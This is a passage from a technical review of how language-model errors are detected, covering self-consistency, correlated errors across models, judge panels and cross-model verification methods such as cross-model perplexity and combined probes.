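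The participants wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and didn't record which version of each model they used. Ding therefore repeated the comparison with dated versions from April 2025, using 20 samples on 48 questions. GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than GPT-4.1-mini (89 versus 82 percent on average), but both got 48 percent of the questions right. This supports the finding that more agreement need not mean more accuracy. It doesn't show that 48 percent is a typical error rate for high-agreement answers, because the main audit covers one old model family on two deliberately hard question sets.

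### Reasoning models make fewer but more concentrated errors

GPT-4.1 was not trained to work through a problem at length before answering, as reasoning models are. Althoubi studied the effect of such reasoning with Alibaba's Qwen3, which lets users switch it on or off without changing the model's weights. Comparing the two modes avoids the differences in size and training that complicate most comparisons between models. Two sizes of Qwen3 and four other models answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks, eight times each.

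Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem match. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, the collision index is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

with the sum running over the different wrong answers. If five samples are wrong and four of them give the same answer, C is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4), or 0.6.

Switching reasoning on raised the average index in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 for Qwen3-32B. The index still rose in nine of the comparisons when Althoubi included only problems on which the model made at least two errors in both modes; the tenth had too few such problems. Althoubi ran this check because reasoning might raise the average by fixing the easy problems and leaving those with a tempting wrong answer.

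Reasoning also made the models right more often. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37 to 14 percent on average. But agreement was no better at finding the remaining wrong answers, and may have been slightly worse. On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, its AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.89 to 0.83 for Qwen3-32B when reasoning was turned on, though the drop did not appear on every benchmark.

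The spread of the eight answers had an average AUROC of 0.83 to 0.88 across the models Althoubi tested. These models were all post-trained, so Huang and colleagues' 0.51 is not typical of post-trained models. Probability was a less reliable signal. For Qwen3-8B, a higher probability on the answer itself was associated with right answers when reasoning was off, but with wrong answers when it was on. Althoubi also weighted votes by confidence signals, which did not significantly beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark.

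### Certain errors on facts the model knows

Some stable errors are not due to missing knowledge. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for questions that a model answers correctly when asked plainly but gets wrong with high certainty in a slightly different setting.

1. They kept only questions that the model consistently answered correctly, using one greedy answer and five samples at temperature 0.5.
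2. They put each question after a short introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob prepare for a test, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes.
3. When the answer became wrong, they measured the model's certainty by the first token's probability, by the gap between the two most probable tokens, and by semantic entropy.

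The threshold for "certain" was the level that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10 and 40 percent of the errors were still above it, depending on the model, setting and measure. Post-training made the problem worse. In the child setting, about a fifth of the errors by the base version of Mistral-7B had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the post-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

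These errors also recurred across the two settings more often than chance would predict, although most of them depended on the introduction. When semantic entropy was used to measure certainty, 19 percent of the TriviaQA questions that post-trained Mistral got wrong with certainty in either setting were ones it got wrong with certainty in both. For random subsets of its errors, the overlap was 7 percent.

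The Alice and Bob version is a questionable test of what a model gets wrong. Its introduction describes Alice as the smarter student and has Bob answer, so a model that gives a wrong answer may be imitating a weaker student. The child version doesn't have this problem, and it also produced high-certainty errors.

Resampling the same prompt won't catch these errors, but asking the plain question would, because the model answers it correctly. They resemble the semantic illusions described in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, which an equivalent wording of the prompt can correct. Simhi and colleagues excluded cases where the model has learned something false, which rewording is less likely to fix.

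### Invented details in long answers

The tests so far use short answers. In a long answer, a model can invent one fact and then build on it, so that later false claims fit the earlier one. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that detectors based on a model's own samples are largely blind to the later claims. The argument compares the probability of each token under the model, p_M, with its probability under a stronger reference model, p_O:

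δ = log p_M − log p_O.

Chakrabarti calls the variance of δ over the possible next tokens "risk". Computing it requires p_O, so a detector that has only the first model's samples can't measure it. After an invented claim begins, the model's own uncertainty falls back within about one token, while the risk takes three to five tokens to fall by half.

To test the prediction, Chakrabarti scored false claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A Claude model with web search decided which claims had support. For each false claim, a classifier judged whether each of 25 other samples supported it, contradicted it or did neither. The score was the entropy over those three groups. Claims that directly followed another false claim had 28 to 34 percent lower entropy than claims that began a run of false ones. For the largest model, the follow-on claims averaged 0.17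 nats and the first claims averaged 0.26. There were also almost four times as many follow-on claims as first claims.

But low entropy here doesn't necessarily mean that the samples repeat the error. If a model invents a scientist's university and then a prize the scientist won there, the other samples may never mention the prize. All 25 would then fall into the "neither" group, and the entropy would be zero even though none of them repeated the error. The experiment also compares false claims only with other false claims, so it doesn't show how well the score separates false claims from true ones.

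Chakrabarti extends the argument to SelfCheckGPT but leaves a direct comparison open, and the result could well be different. The prompt version of SelfCheckGPT checks whether each sample supports a sentence, so a sample that never mentions the prize should count against a sentence that does. Neither method is likely to catch the error if every sample invents the same prize, and Chakrabarti's experiment doesn't isolate that case.

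### Evidence on newer models

Most of these measurements come from small or older models. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested stronger models from 2025 on the American law school admission test. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each missed only 1 to 2 percent of 1,037 questions, and a majority vote over five samples made no meaningful difference. Voting should have removed many of the errors if they were mostly random, so this hints that the remaining errors are stable. But each model made only about 12 to 22 errors, so a modest improvement would be hard to detect.

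The closest thing to a measurement on 2026 frontier models is Ding's small check of three Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions.

| Model | High-agreement answers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% |

Opus, the largest of the three, reached 80 percent agreement on 88 percent of the questions, but its most common answer was right on only 58 percent, compared with 63 percent for Sonnet. Ding could not control the temperature, and 48 questions are too few to rank the models with confidence. No comparable measurements appear to exist for the stronger models released since.

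Ding also checked whether the Claude models repeated GPT-4.1's mistakes. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 15 questions for Haiku, 10 of 14 for Sonnet and 6 of 12 for Opus. Given how often each model chose each letter when wrong, chance would produce matches on about 31, 38 and 27 percent of these questions, respectively. The excess was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. Faulty answer keys could account for some of the matches. Where the shared errors are real, asking a model from another company would have made the wrong answer look more trustworthy.

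## Do different models make the same mistakes?

Asking a second model can expose an error that the first model repeats, but only if the second model gets the question right or gets it wrong in a different way. Like Ding's small test, larger studies covering hundreds of models indicate that models share wrong answers more often than they would by chance.

### Two models wrong together

Suppose one model is wrong on a share p₁ of questions and another on a share p₂. The share that both get wrong is

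p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)),

a standard result that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply to pairs of language models. Here r is the error correlation. To compute it, write 1 for each question a model misses and 0 for each one it gets right, then take the ordinary correlation between the two models' lists. The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the excess.

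If two models are each wrong on 10 percent of questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 percent. If the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.3, both are wrong on 3.7 percent (0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09). The second model is then also wrong on 37 percent of the questions the first gets wrong, instead of 10 percent.

On yes-or-no questions, two wrong answers always match. With r at 0.3, when these two models agree, they are wrong 4.2 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent if their errors were independent. Agreement is still more reliable than one model alone, which is wrong 10 percent of the time, but it is much weaker evidence than it would be with independent errors.

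The checker's accuracy also matters. Replacing the second model with one that is wrong 30 percent of the time raises the share that both miss to 4.4 percent, even though the new model's errors are less correlated with the first's (r = 0.1).

### Nine judges, about two votes

Correlation also limits what a larger panel can add. If every pair among n models has error correlation r, the average of their errors is as noisy as the average of

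n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. This is the effective number of votes, a formula from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 provide 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two votes. Adding judges barely helps, because the formula can never exceed 1/r. A hundred judges with the same correlation would provide 2.2.

Those nine judges are real models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Kohli (2026) tested in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The 0.44 comes from RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses. A majority vote of the nine was right 92.7 percent of the time, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached 99.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95.5 percent by itself, so adding the other eight votes made the result worse, though a user couldn't have identified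 Claude as the best judge without an answer key.

Kohli's main test used 1,000 pairs of sentences. Nine judges decided whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the right answer was the most common label among 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs; independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. On 29 of the 51, they also chose the same wrong label. As a result, 9.1 percent of the panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong, while independent judges would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02 percent of the time.

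Some of these errors are debatable. Of the 51 pairs, 36 came from the third of the test on which people disagreed most, so the judges may only have sided with a large minority. But ambiguity can't fully explain the errors, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80 percent of people chose the same label.

Kohli also tried rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature to 0.5, but the panel was still worth about 2.2 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered that to 1.9. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy only raised the majority vote's score from 72.0 to 72.2 percent. By Kohli's estimate, ten human labels are worth four to six votes on tests of this kind, so people make more varied mistakes than these models do.

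### Questions that every model misses

Error correlation and the effective number of votes both describe pairs of models. With three or more models, they don't determine how often the whole group fails. Consider three models that are each wrong on half of all questions:

- In the first group, all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions. On the rest, exactly one is wrong, and each model takes an equal share of those errors.
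- In the second group, all three are right on a quarter of the questions. On the rest, exactly two are wrong, and each pair takes an equal share.

In both groups, any two models are both wrong on a quarter of the questions, as they would be if their errors were independent, so every correlation between two models' errors is zero. Yet a majority vote is right 75 percent of the time in the first group and 25 percent in the second.

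In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) considers the many systems that combine models by returning one of their answers, chosen by voting or by a program that picks which model responds. None of these systems can be right when every model is wrong. If β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β, however the answer is chosen. Chen calls this limit the co-failure ceiling.

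A simple model shows why enlarging the group stops helping. Suppose that a share π of questions defeats every model, and that on the rest each of m models errs independently with probability a. Then

β = π + (1 − π)aᵐ.

With π at 5 percent and a at 30 percent, one model is wrong on 33.5 percent of questions. Three models are all wrong on 7.6 percent and ten on 5.0 percent, and adding more models can't reduce this below 5 percent. The correlation between any two of these models is only about 0.1, so a developer who looked only at pairs would probably expect the models in a large group to all be wrong much less often.

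Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, from small open models to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and measured β, the share of problems that every model gets wrong. On 330 competition maths problems from MATH-500, all 67 models were wrong on 17, so β was 5.2 percent. The best single model scored 83.6 percent, and a method that always picked a correct answer when any model gave one would score 94.8 percent. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted a β of 2.1 percent. Because all the models failed on only 17 problems, the estimate of β is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.0 to 8.1 percent.

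Some of those 17 may also be faults in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024), an early study of errors shared by every model tested, used published answers from 37 models to MMLU-Pro, a set of more than 12,000 questions on many subjects, most with ten options. All 37 models missed 160 of the questions. If they had picked wrong options at random, the most popular wrong answer to each question would have drawn about 23 percent of the models. The actual share ranged fairly evenly from there up to 100 percent, so the models often converged on the same error, but not always.

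On seven of the 160 questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same answer that the key marked wrong, but on six of those seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley judged that the key was right for most questions, but when nearly all models agree on an answer that the key marks wrong, that is a good reason to check the key first.

The form of the question also affects β. Chen gave models 79 of the GPQA Diamond science questions, first with the answer options and then without them. Every question was answered correctly by at least one model when the options were given, but every model missed the same ten questions (12.7 percent) without them, as graded by a panel of five language models. Guessing explains much of the difference. If 50 models guess at random among four options, at least one will almost certainly be right, but a guess at an open question is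 rarely right.

β is an incomplete measure of which errors agreement checks would miss, because it counts a question as missed even if every model gives a different wrong answer. Voting couldn't find the right answer in that case, but the disagreement would be an obvious warning. Matching wrong answers are dangerous because they give no such warning.

### When a mixture of models does help

Different models still make more varied errors than repeated samples from one model do. On MMLU-Pro, Chen found an error correlation of 0.80 between samples from the best single model and 0.42 between six models of similar accuracy. At those correlations, three samples from one model count as about 1.2 independent votes, and one vote from each of three different models as about 1.6. Voting across three of the six models beat voting over three samples from one model by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

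The models need to be about equally good for this to work. Chen also tried all 455 groups of three from 15 models of mixed quality. On MMLU-Pro, the majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best model in the group, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

Learning how much weight to give each model can avoid this problem. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models to estimate the probability of events listed on a prediction market. Two programs learned from 160 earlier questions how to combine the estimates. On 94 later questions, whose outcomes came after all the models' training data ended, both programs beat every individual model and simple averages. Douven attributes this to the weak correlation between the models' errors. However, the programs needed past questions with known outcomes. The task was also forecasting, where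 combining estimates can improve a probability even if no single model is reliably right.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

The largest study of matching errors is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) (a different team from Kim, Gal and colleagues, who studied rewording). They used two public leaderboards that record each model's answer to each question. Hugging Face's leaderboard supplied 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's Helm supplied 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. For every pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong option.

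On Helm, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if the models had picked wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent. The results are more similar after accounting for chance agreement, which is higher when there are fewer options. Helm's average was 40 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and Hugging Face's was 34 percent.

These figures apply only to questions that both models miss. Multiplying them by the fraction of questions both models miss gives how often the two models give the same wrong answer across all questions. In the earlier example, two models with 10 percent error and a correlation of 0.3 were both wrong on 3.7 percent of questions. If their wrong answers match 60 percent of the time, they give the same wrong answer on 2.2 percent of all questions. With independent errors and random wrong options, the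 figure would be 0.33 percent, nearly seven times lower.

Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because exam writers usually include wrong options meant to tempt people. Two models could choose the same tempting option without being unusually similar. Whatever the explanation for the match, the risk is the same for a user who treats it as confirmation.

When two models both get a question wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they come from the same company. The increase was 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 points on Helm, after accounting for features such as size and accuracy. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. These effects are small compared with the agreement between unrelated models, and Gorbett and colleagues also found little benefit in pairing models from different families.

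Different brand names also don't guarantee different models. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the Helm questions that both missed, which were about 22 percent of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

### Better models are more alike

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar errors. They estimate that, on Helm, two models from different companies choose the same wrong option on about 74 percent of the questions both get wrong if each is one standard deviation above average in accuracy, compared with about 52 percent if each is one standard deviation below. The effect was smaller on Hugging Face.

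Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. An older one, error consistency, counts how often two models are both right or both wrong and adjusts for chance. It treats two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ. The new measure, called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), compares the answers themselves:

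CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

To get the observed agreement, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, add up the results for each question, and average over all questions. This is the chance that one random answer from each model would match. The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would produce:

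a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1),

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option and k is the number of options. If both averages are 0.7 and there are four options, the expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.70 would then give a CAPA of 0.18/0.48, or about 0.38. Zero means no more agreement than independence would produce, and 1 is the maximum.

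Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Average similarity rose with accuracy on both sets.

CAPA also counts matching right answers, so it isn't a pure measure of shared errors. Suppose two models put all their probability on the right answer for the same half of a four-option test and spread it evenly over the options on the other half. Their CAPA is 0.33, although their wrong answers match no more often than chance. Kim and colleagues' measure avoids this problem because it includes only questions that both models get wrong, so the two studies together provide stronger evidence than either alone.

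Both results might partly reflect which questions better models still miss, since these may have an especially tempting wrong option or an incorrect answer key. Goel and colleagues tested for this and found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty probably isn't the main cause. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, but the researchers didn't establish why.

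Similarity also distorts the scores that models give one another. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B graded written answers without an answer key. It marked 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, compared with 67 percent for Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B got only 41 percent right, while Llama-3.1-70B got 51 percent. All nine judges in the study tended to give higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy.

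### Can 9.6 percent and 60 percent both be right?

Tan and colleagues describe self-consistent errors as mostly specific to one model, because Llama3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6 percent of those made by Qwen2.5-14B. Kim and colleagues measured something different, so their results do not necessarily contradict this finding.

| Comparison | Questions counted | What counts as a match | Match by chance | Observed |
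|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen is consistently wrong | Llama consistently gives the same wrong answer | Close to 0 | 9.6% |
| Kim and colleagues, Helm | Both models are wrong | Both choose the same option | 33% | 60% |
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | Both models are wrong | Both choose the same option | 13% | 42% |

The two studies differ most in which questions they count. Tan and colleagues include questions that Llama answered correctly, which can never be matches. Kim and colleagues count only questions that both models got wrong. When they instead counted every question that at least one model missed, agreement fell to about 24 percent on both leaderboards.

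Tan and colleagues use a different denominator, one particular model's errors, but a rough conversion is possible. If two equally accurate models fit the Helm averages, then for every 100 questions on which they give the same wrong answer, they both miss about 167 (100/0.60) and at least one misses about 417 (100/0.24). Each model therefore misses about 292 and repeats about 34 percent of the other's errors. Comparing the two studies on this similar basis reduces the gap from 60 versus 9.6 percent to about 34 versus 9.6 percent.

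Several other differences could account for the rest. On a question with four options, two wrong answers match a third of the time by chance. Tan and colleagues used open-ended science and trivia questions, which have many possible wrong answers, so chance matches are rare. They also counted a match only if Llama repeated the error consistently, while Kim and colleagues compared one answer from each model. Finally, Llama was five times the size of Qwen and probably got many of the questions right. If it missed half of them, the 9.6 percent would be 19 percent of the questions that both models missed.

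Both findings therefore seem reasonable. Models share errors far more often than they would by chance, but a second model still doesn't repeat most of the first one's errors. The repeat rate on open-ended questions is less certain, because the 9.6 percent figure comes from one pair of models. That figure also understates the risk for someone who asks Llama only once, since Llama might give Qwen's wrong answer in some samples but not others.

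The more errors two models share, the less reliable their agreement is. Suppose each model is wrong on 10 percent of questions. If the second repeats a third of the first one's errors, about 4 percent of the answers they agree on will be wrong. If it repeats a tenth of them, about 1 percent will be.

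## Can a second model's disagreement expose a confident error?

If a second model doesn't repeat most of the first one's stable errors, its disagreement should reveal some of them. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) gives an example in which Meta's Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942 instead of 1941. Resampling won't expose the error if Llama always gives that answer, but Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B assigns "1942" a low probability.

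The idea dates to at least 2023, when *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues) added reworded questions and a second model to the usual self-consistency check. Newer methods use the second model's answers, its token probabilities or its hidden states.

### Comparing the models' answers

Hamidieh and colleagues measure how similar sampled answers are in meaning. A small model converts each answer into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they are identical. Let S_self be the average similarity among one model's own answers, and S_cross the average similarity between its answers and those of other models of about the same size. Then

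sampling uncertainty = 1 − S_self

cross-model uncertainty = S_self − S_cross

total uncertainty = sampling + cross-model = 1 − S_cross.

The cross-model term measures how much more similar a model's answers are to each other than to the other models' answers. Self-agreement cancels out of the total, which is the average difference between the model's answers and those of the other models.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested this on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from five different developers. The ten tasks covered question answering, school maths, translation and summarization, with 100 prompts each. Both scores used ten answers per prompt. Sampling uncertainty took all ten from one model, while total uncertainty took two from each of the five. Averaged over the tasks, the AUROC was 0.65 for sampling uncertainty and 0.73 for total uncertainty. (The paper prints two conflicting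 sets of figures for translation. This average uses the set that matches the gain it reports.)

The AUROC rose most on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, from 0.58 to 0.73. It rose least on TruthfulQA, from 0.53 to 0.56. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the small gain to questions with several valid answers, but it could also occur if the models share the misconceptions that TruthfulQA targets.

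The most relevant test for confident errors used the 5 percent of answers with the lowest sampling uncertainty, pooled over all the tasks. Among these, the cross-model term was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The gap shrank as sampling uncertainty rose. This is good evidence that other models' answers carry information that resampling doesn't provide, but the result compares two plotted distributions, so a user can't work out from it how many confident errors a given threshold would catch.

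Taking more samples from the same model does not replace sampling other models. In a separate experiment on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, 20 samples from one model gave an average AUROC of 0.77, while one sample from each of the five models gave 0.89. The method also helped with larger commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An AUROC of 0.58 is still not far above chance.

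Disagreement from other models can also be misleading. Total uncertainty did worse than sampling uncertainty in eight of the 50 combinations of model and task, and five of those eight involved Llama-3.1-8B. Llama was the most accurate of the five models on the maths problems, but its AUROC there fell from 0.73 with sampling uncertainty to 0.63 with total uncertainty. When the other models disagree with an answer, it looks equally suspicious whether it is right or wrong. Hamidieh and colleagues found that the cross-model term worked best on tasks where the models answered the same questions correctly, and worse where they got different questions right.

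### Reading the first model's answer

Gorbett and Jana's method doesn't require the second model to write anything. It reads the question followed by the first model's answer, in a single pass, and the program records the probability it assigns to each token of that answer. Cross-model perplexity is

CMP = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p_v(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ),

where x is the question, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer and p_v is the second model's probability. A CMP of 1 means that the second model was certain of every token. A CMP of 50 means that the answer was, on average, as surprising as a random pick from 50 equally likely tokens.

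The same pass gives a second score, cross-model entropy (CME), which is the average entropy of the second model's predictions at each position in the answer. CME measures how uncertain those predictions are, whereas CMP measures how unlikely the answer's actual tokens are under the second model.

Gorbett and Jana tested seven models with 0.27 to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, CMP had a mean AUROC of 0.73 over 15 pairs of models, compared with 0.59 for the entropy of the first model's own predictions. CMP had the higher AUROC in 12 of the 15 pairs. But the averages hide large differences, as these AUROCs show.

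| First model, second model | Task | First model's own entropy | CMP | CME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B, Qwen-7B | MMLU | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B | MMLU | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| OLMo-7B, Qwen-7B | TriviaQA with passages | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B, Qwen-7B | TriviaQA with passages | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Qwen-7B, Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA without passages | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

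Qwen's scores for OLMo's answers detected errors very well on MMLU but worse than guessing on TriviaQA. Wording may partly explain the difference. An MMLU answer is a single letter, while a trivia answer can take several forms, and CMP penalizes a correct answer in a form the second model wouldn't have used. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge this problem and recommend CME for such tasks. CME had the best average when the models had passages to read (0.74, against 0.73 for the first model's entropy and 0.66 for CMP). Without passages, the first model's entropy had the best average (0.78, against 0.75 for CMP and 0.74 for CME).

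A simpler check is to ask the second model the same question and see whether its answer matches. Gorbett and Jana tried this on the model pairs whose accuracies differed by more than five percentage points. Comparing answers did slightly better than CMP on MMLU (0.76 versus 0.75) and much better on GSM8K maths problems (0.90 versus 0.62). CMP's advantage is that it takes less compute, except on MMLU, where writing a one-letter answer takes about as much compute as reading one. Asking the second model whether the answer was correct barely beat chance on MMLU and TriviaQA.

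### Combining two models' hidden states

Tan and colleagues go further inside the models. Their cross-model probe works in three steps.

1. Train a probe (an error classifier) on the first model's hidden states at the last token of its answer.
2. Give the question and the same answer to a second model, and train another probe on that model's hidden states.
3. Combine the two error scores:

score = (1 − λ) × (first model's probe) + λ × (second model's probe).

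λ is a number from 0 to 1, chosen by trying values in steps of 0.05 on a set of labelled answers. At λ = 1, the method uses only the text of the first model's answer and not its hidden states, so it could check a closed commercial model.

Adding the second model raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86 when Tan and colleagues trained and tested on the same question set. The average rose from 0.75 to 0.83 when they trained on one set and tested on another. These are the only scores in this comparison from a test set in which every wrong answer was a self-consistent error.

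They also varied the second model while checking answers from Qwen2.5-7B to the science questions of SciQ. The first model's probe alone scored 0.825.

| Second model | Family | Second model's probe alone | Combined | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Same | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Different | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Same | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |
| Llama3.1-70B | Different | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |

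Using a large second model instead of a small one raised the combined score by about 0.03, while choosing one from another family raised it by about 0.01. Neither small model was better than Qwen2.5-7B at spotting these errors, yet both improved the combined score. With the large models, almost all of the gain came from the second model alone. These results come from one set of answers to one set of questions, so a difference of 0.01 could easily be noise.

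### What happens to "1942"

Suppose the first model answers "1942" in every sample, while a second model puts 97 percent of its probability on 1941, 2 percent on 1942 and 1 percent on 1943. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each year is one token and that two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

The first model's sampled answers all agree, so its sampling uncertainty is 0. They match the second model's answers only 2 percent of the time, so the cross-model term and the total are both 0.98. CMP is 1/0.02, or 50. For the probe, suppose the first model's hidden states give an error score of 0.3 and the second model's give 0.9. With λ at 0.5, the combined score is 0.6.

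Now suppose that the second model makes the same mistake, with 97 percent on 1942 and 2 percent on 1941.

| Score for the answer "1942" | Second model favours 1941 | Second model favours 1942 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling uncertainty | 0 | 0 |
| Total uncertainty | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| CMP | 50 | 1.03 |
| CME | 0.15 nats | 0.15 nats |
| Combined probe score | 0.6 | Perhaps 0.3 |

When both models favour 1942, total uncertainty and CMP have the same values as they would if both correctly favoured 1941, so no threshold can separate the two cases. Gorbett and Jana found the same pattern when Llama-3-8B read OLMo's answers on MMLU. The average CMP was about nine times higher when only OLMo was wrong than in the remaining cases, which included questions that both models got wrong.

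CME misses the error in both columns because the second model is equally confident whichever year it favours. CME can flag an error only when the second model is uncertain.

The probe has a better chance of catching an error that both models make, because it is trained on labelled mistakes and doesn't need the second model to rank another answer higher. Both models' hidden states might contain some trace of the error. But the figure of 0.3 is a guess, and Tan and colleagues didn't score shared errors separately.

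The real version of total uncertainty would also give a less decisive result than 0.98, because embeddings of "1941" and "1942" are probably quite similar. On TriviaQA, Hamidieh and colleagues raised the average AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86 by replacing embeddings with an entailment classifier.

### When to call the second model

A second model adds cost, so a developer may want to use it on only some of the answers. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, propose doing so when self-consistency is middling:

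1. Sample ten answers from the first model and measure their average disagreement.
2. Accept the answer if the disagreement is below a lower threshold, and flag it as an error if it is above an upper one.
3. In between, sample ten answers from the second model, measure how much the two sets disagree, and flag the answer if that exceeds a third threshold.

They reason that very consistent answers are probably right and very inconsistent ones probably wrong, so a second opinion is most useful for answers in between, though they say this isn't guaranteed. They use a labelled set of questions to set the thresholds so that a chosen share p of the answers goes to the second model.

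With Llama-3-70B as the second model, checking every answer raised the AUROC by about 0.10 on two question sets and 0.07 on a third. Checking 40 to 49 percent of the answers achieved 70 percent of that gain, and checking 72 to 87 percent achieved 95 percent. The middling cases are therefore a good place to start, but checking only a narrow middle band would miss much of the gain.

Hamidieh and colleagues object that the rule skips the answers for which they found a second model most informative. A self-consistent error has almost no disagreement among its samples, so it falls below the lower threshold and is never sent to the second model.

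The two teams are partly answering different questions. In the earlier example, a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and its samples are unanimous on 56 right answers and 9 wrong ones. The samples disagree on the other 35 questions, where 14 answers are right and 21 wrong. Those 35 answers are already suspect, so a second model can help there mainly by identifying some of the right ones. The remaining nine errors can be found only by checking the 65 unanimous answers.

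Suppose the second model contradicts two thirds of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones. Using it to check the unanimous answers would catch six of the nine errors, and the error rate among the answers the user still trusts would fall from 14 to 6 percent. It would also flag five or six right answers, so almost half of the alarms would be false.

Checking only the answers with middling self-agreement is a reasonable way to get the best average score on a fixed budget, but a poor choice when confident errors are the main concern, as in medicine or law. In those cases it is better to check the unanimous answers first, or to check every answer with a method that takes little compute, such as CMP.

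Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, measured the errors a similar rule misses. They drew four samples per question from small models and called a checker only if the samples disagreed. On JEEBench, a set of hard maths problems, 46 percent of the unanimous answers were wrong, and none of these errors were checked. The rule made sense for their purpose because they wanted to choose the best of the four answers, and there is nothing to choose when all four match.

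However, only a tenth of the JEEBench answers were unanimous, and the models got about three quarters of all the problems wrong. The unchecked errors were therefore only about 6 percent of all errors. Larger models' errors are more often self-consistent, so the same rule would probably miss a greater share of them.

### Does the second model need to be better, or only different?

Accuracy and difference help in separate ways. For a check that simply compares two answers,

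AUROC = ½ (1 + w − r),

where w is the share of wrong answers that the second model contradicts and r is the share of right answers that it contradicts. It contradicts a right answer only when it is wrong itself, so a more accurate model has a lower r. It fails to contradict a wrong answer only when it repeats the error, so w depends on how many errors the two models share.

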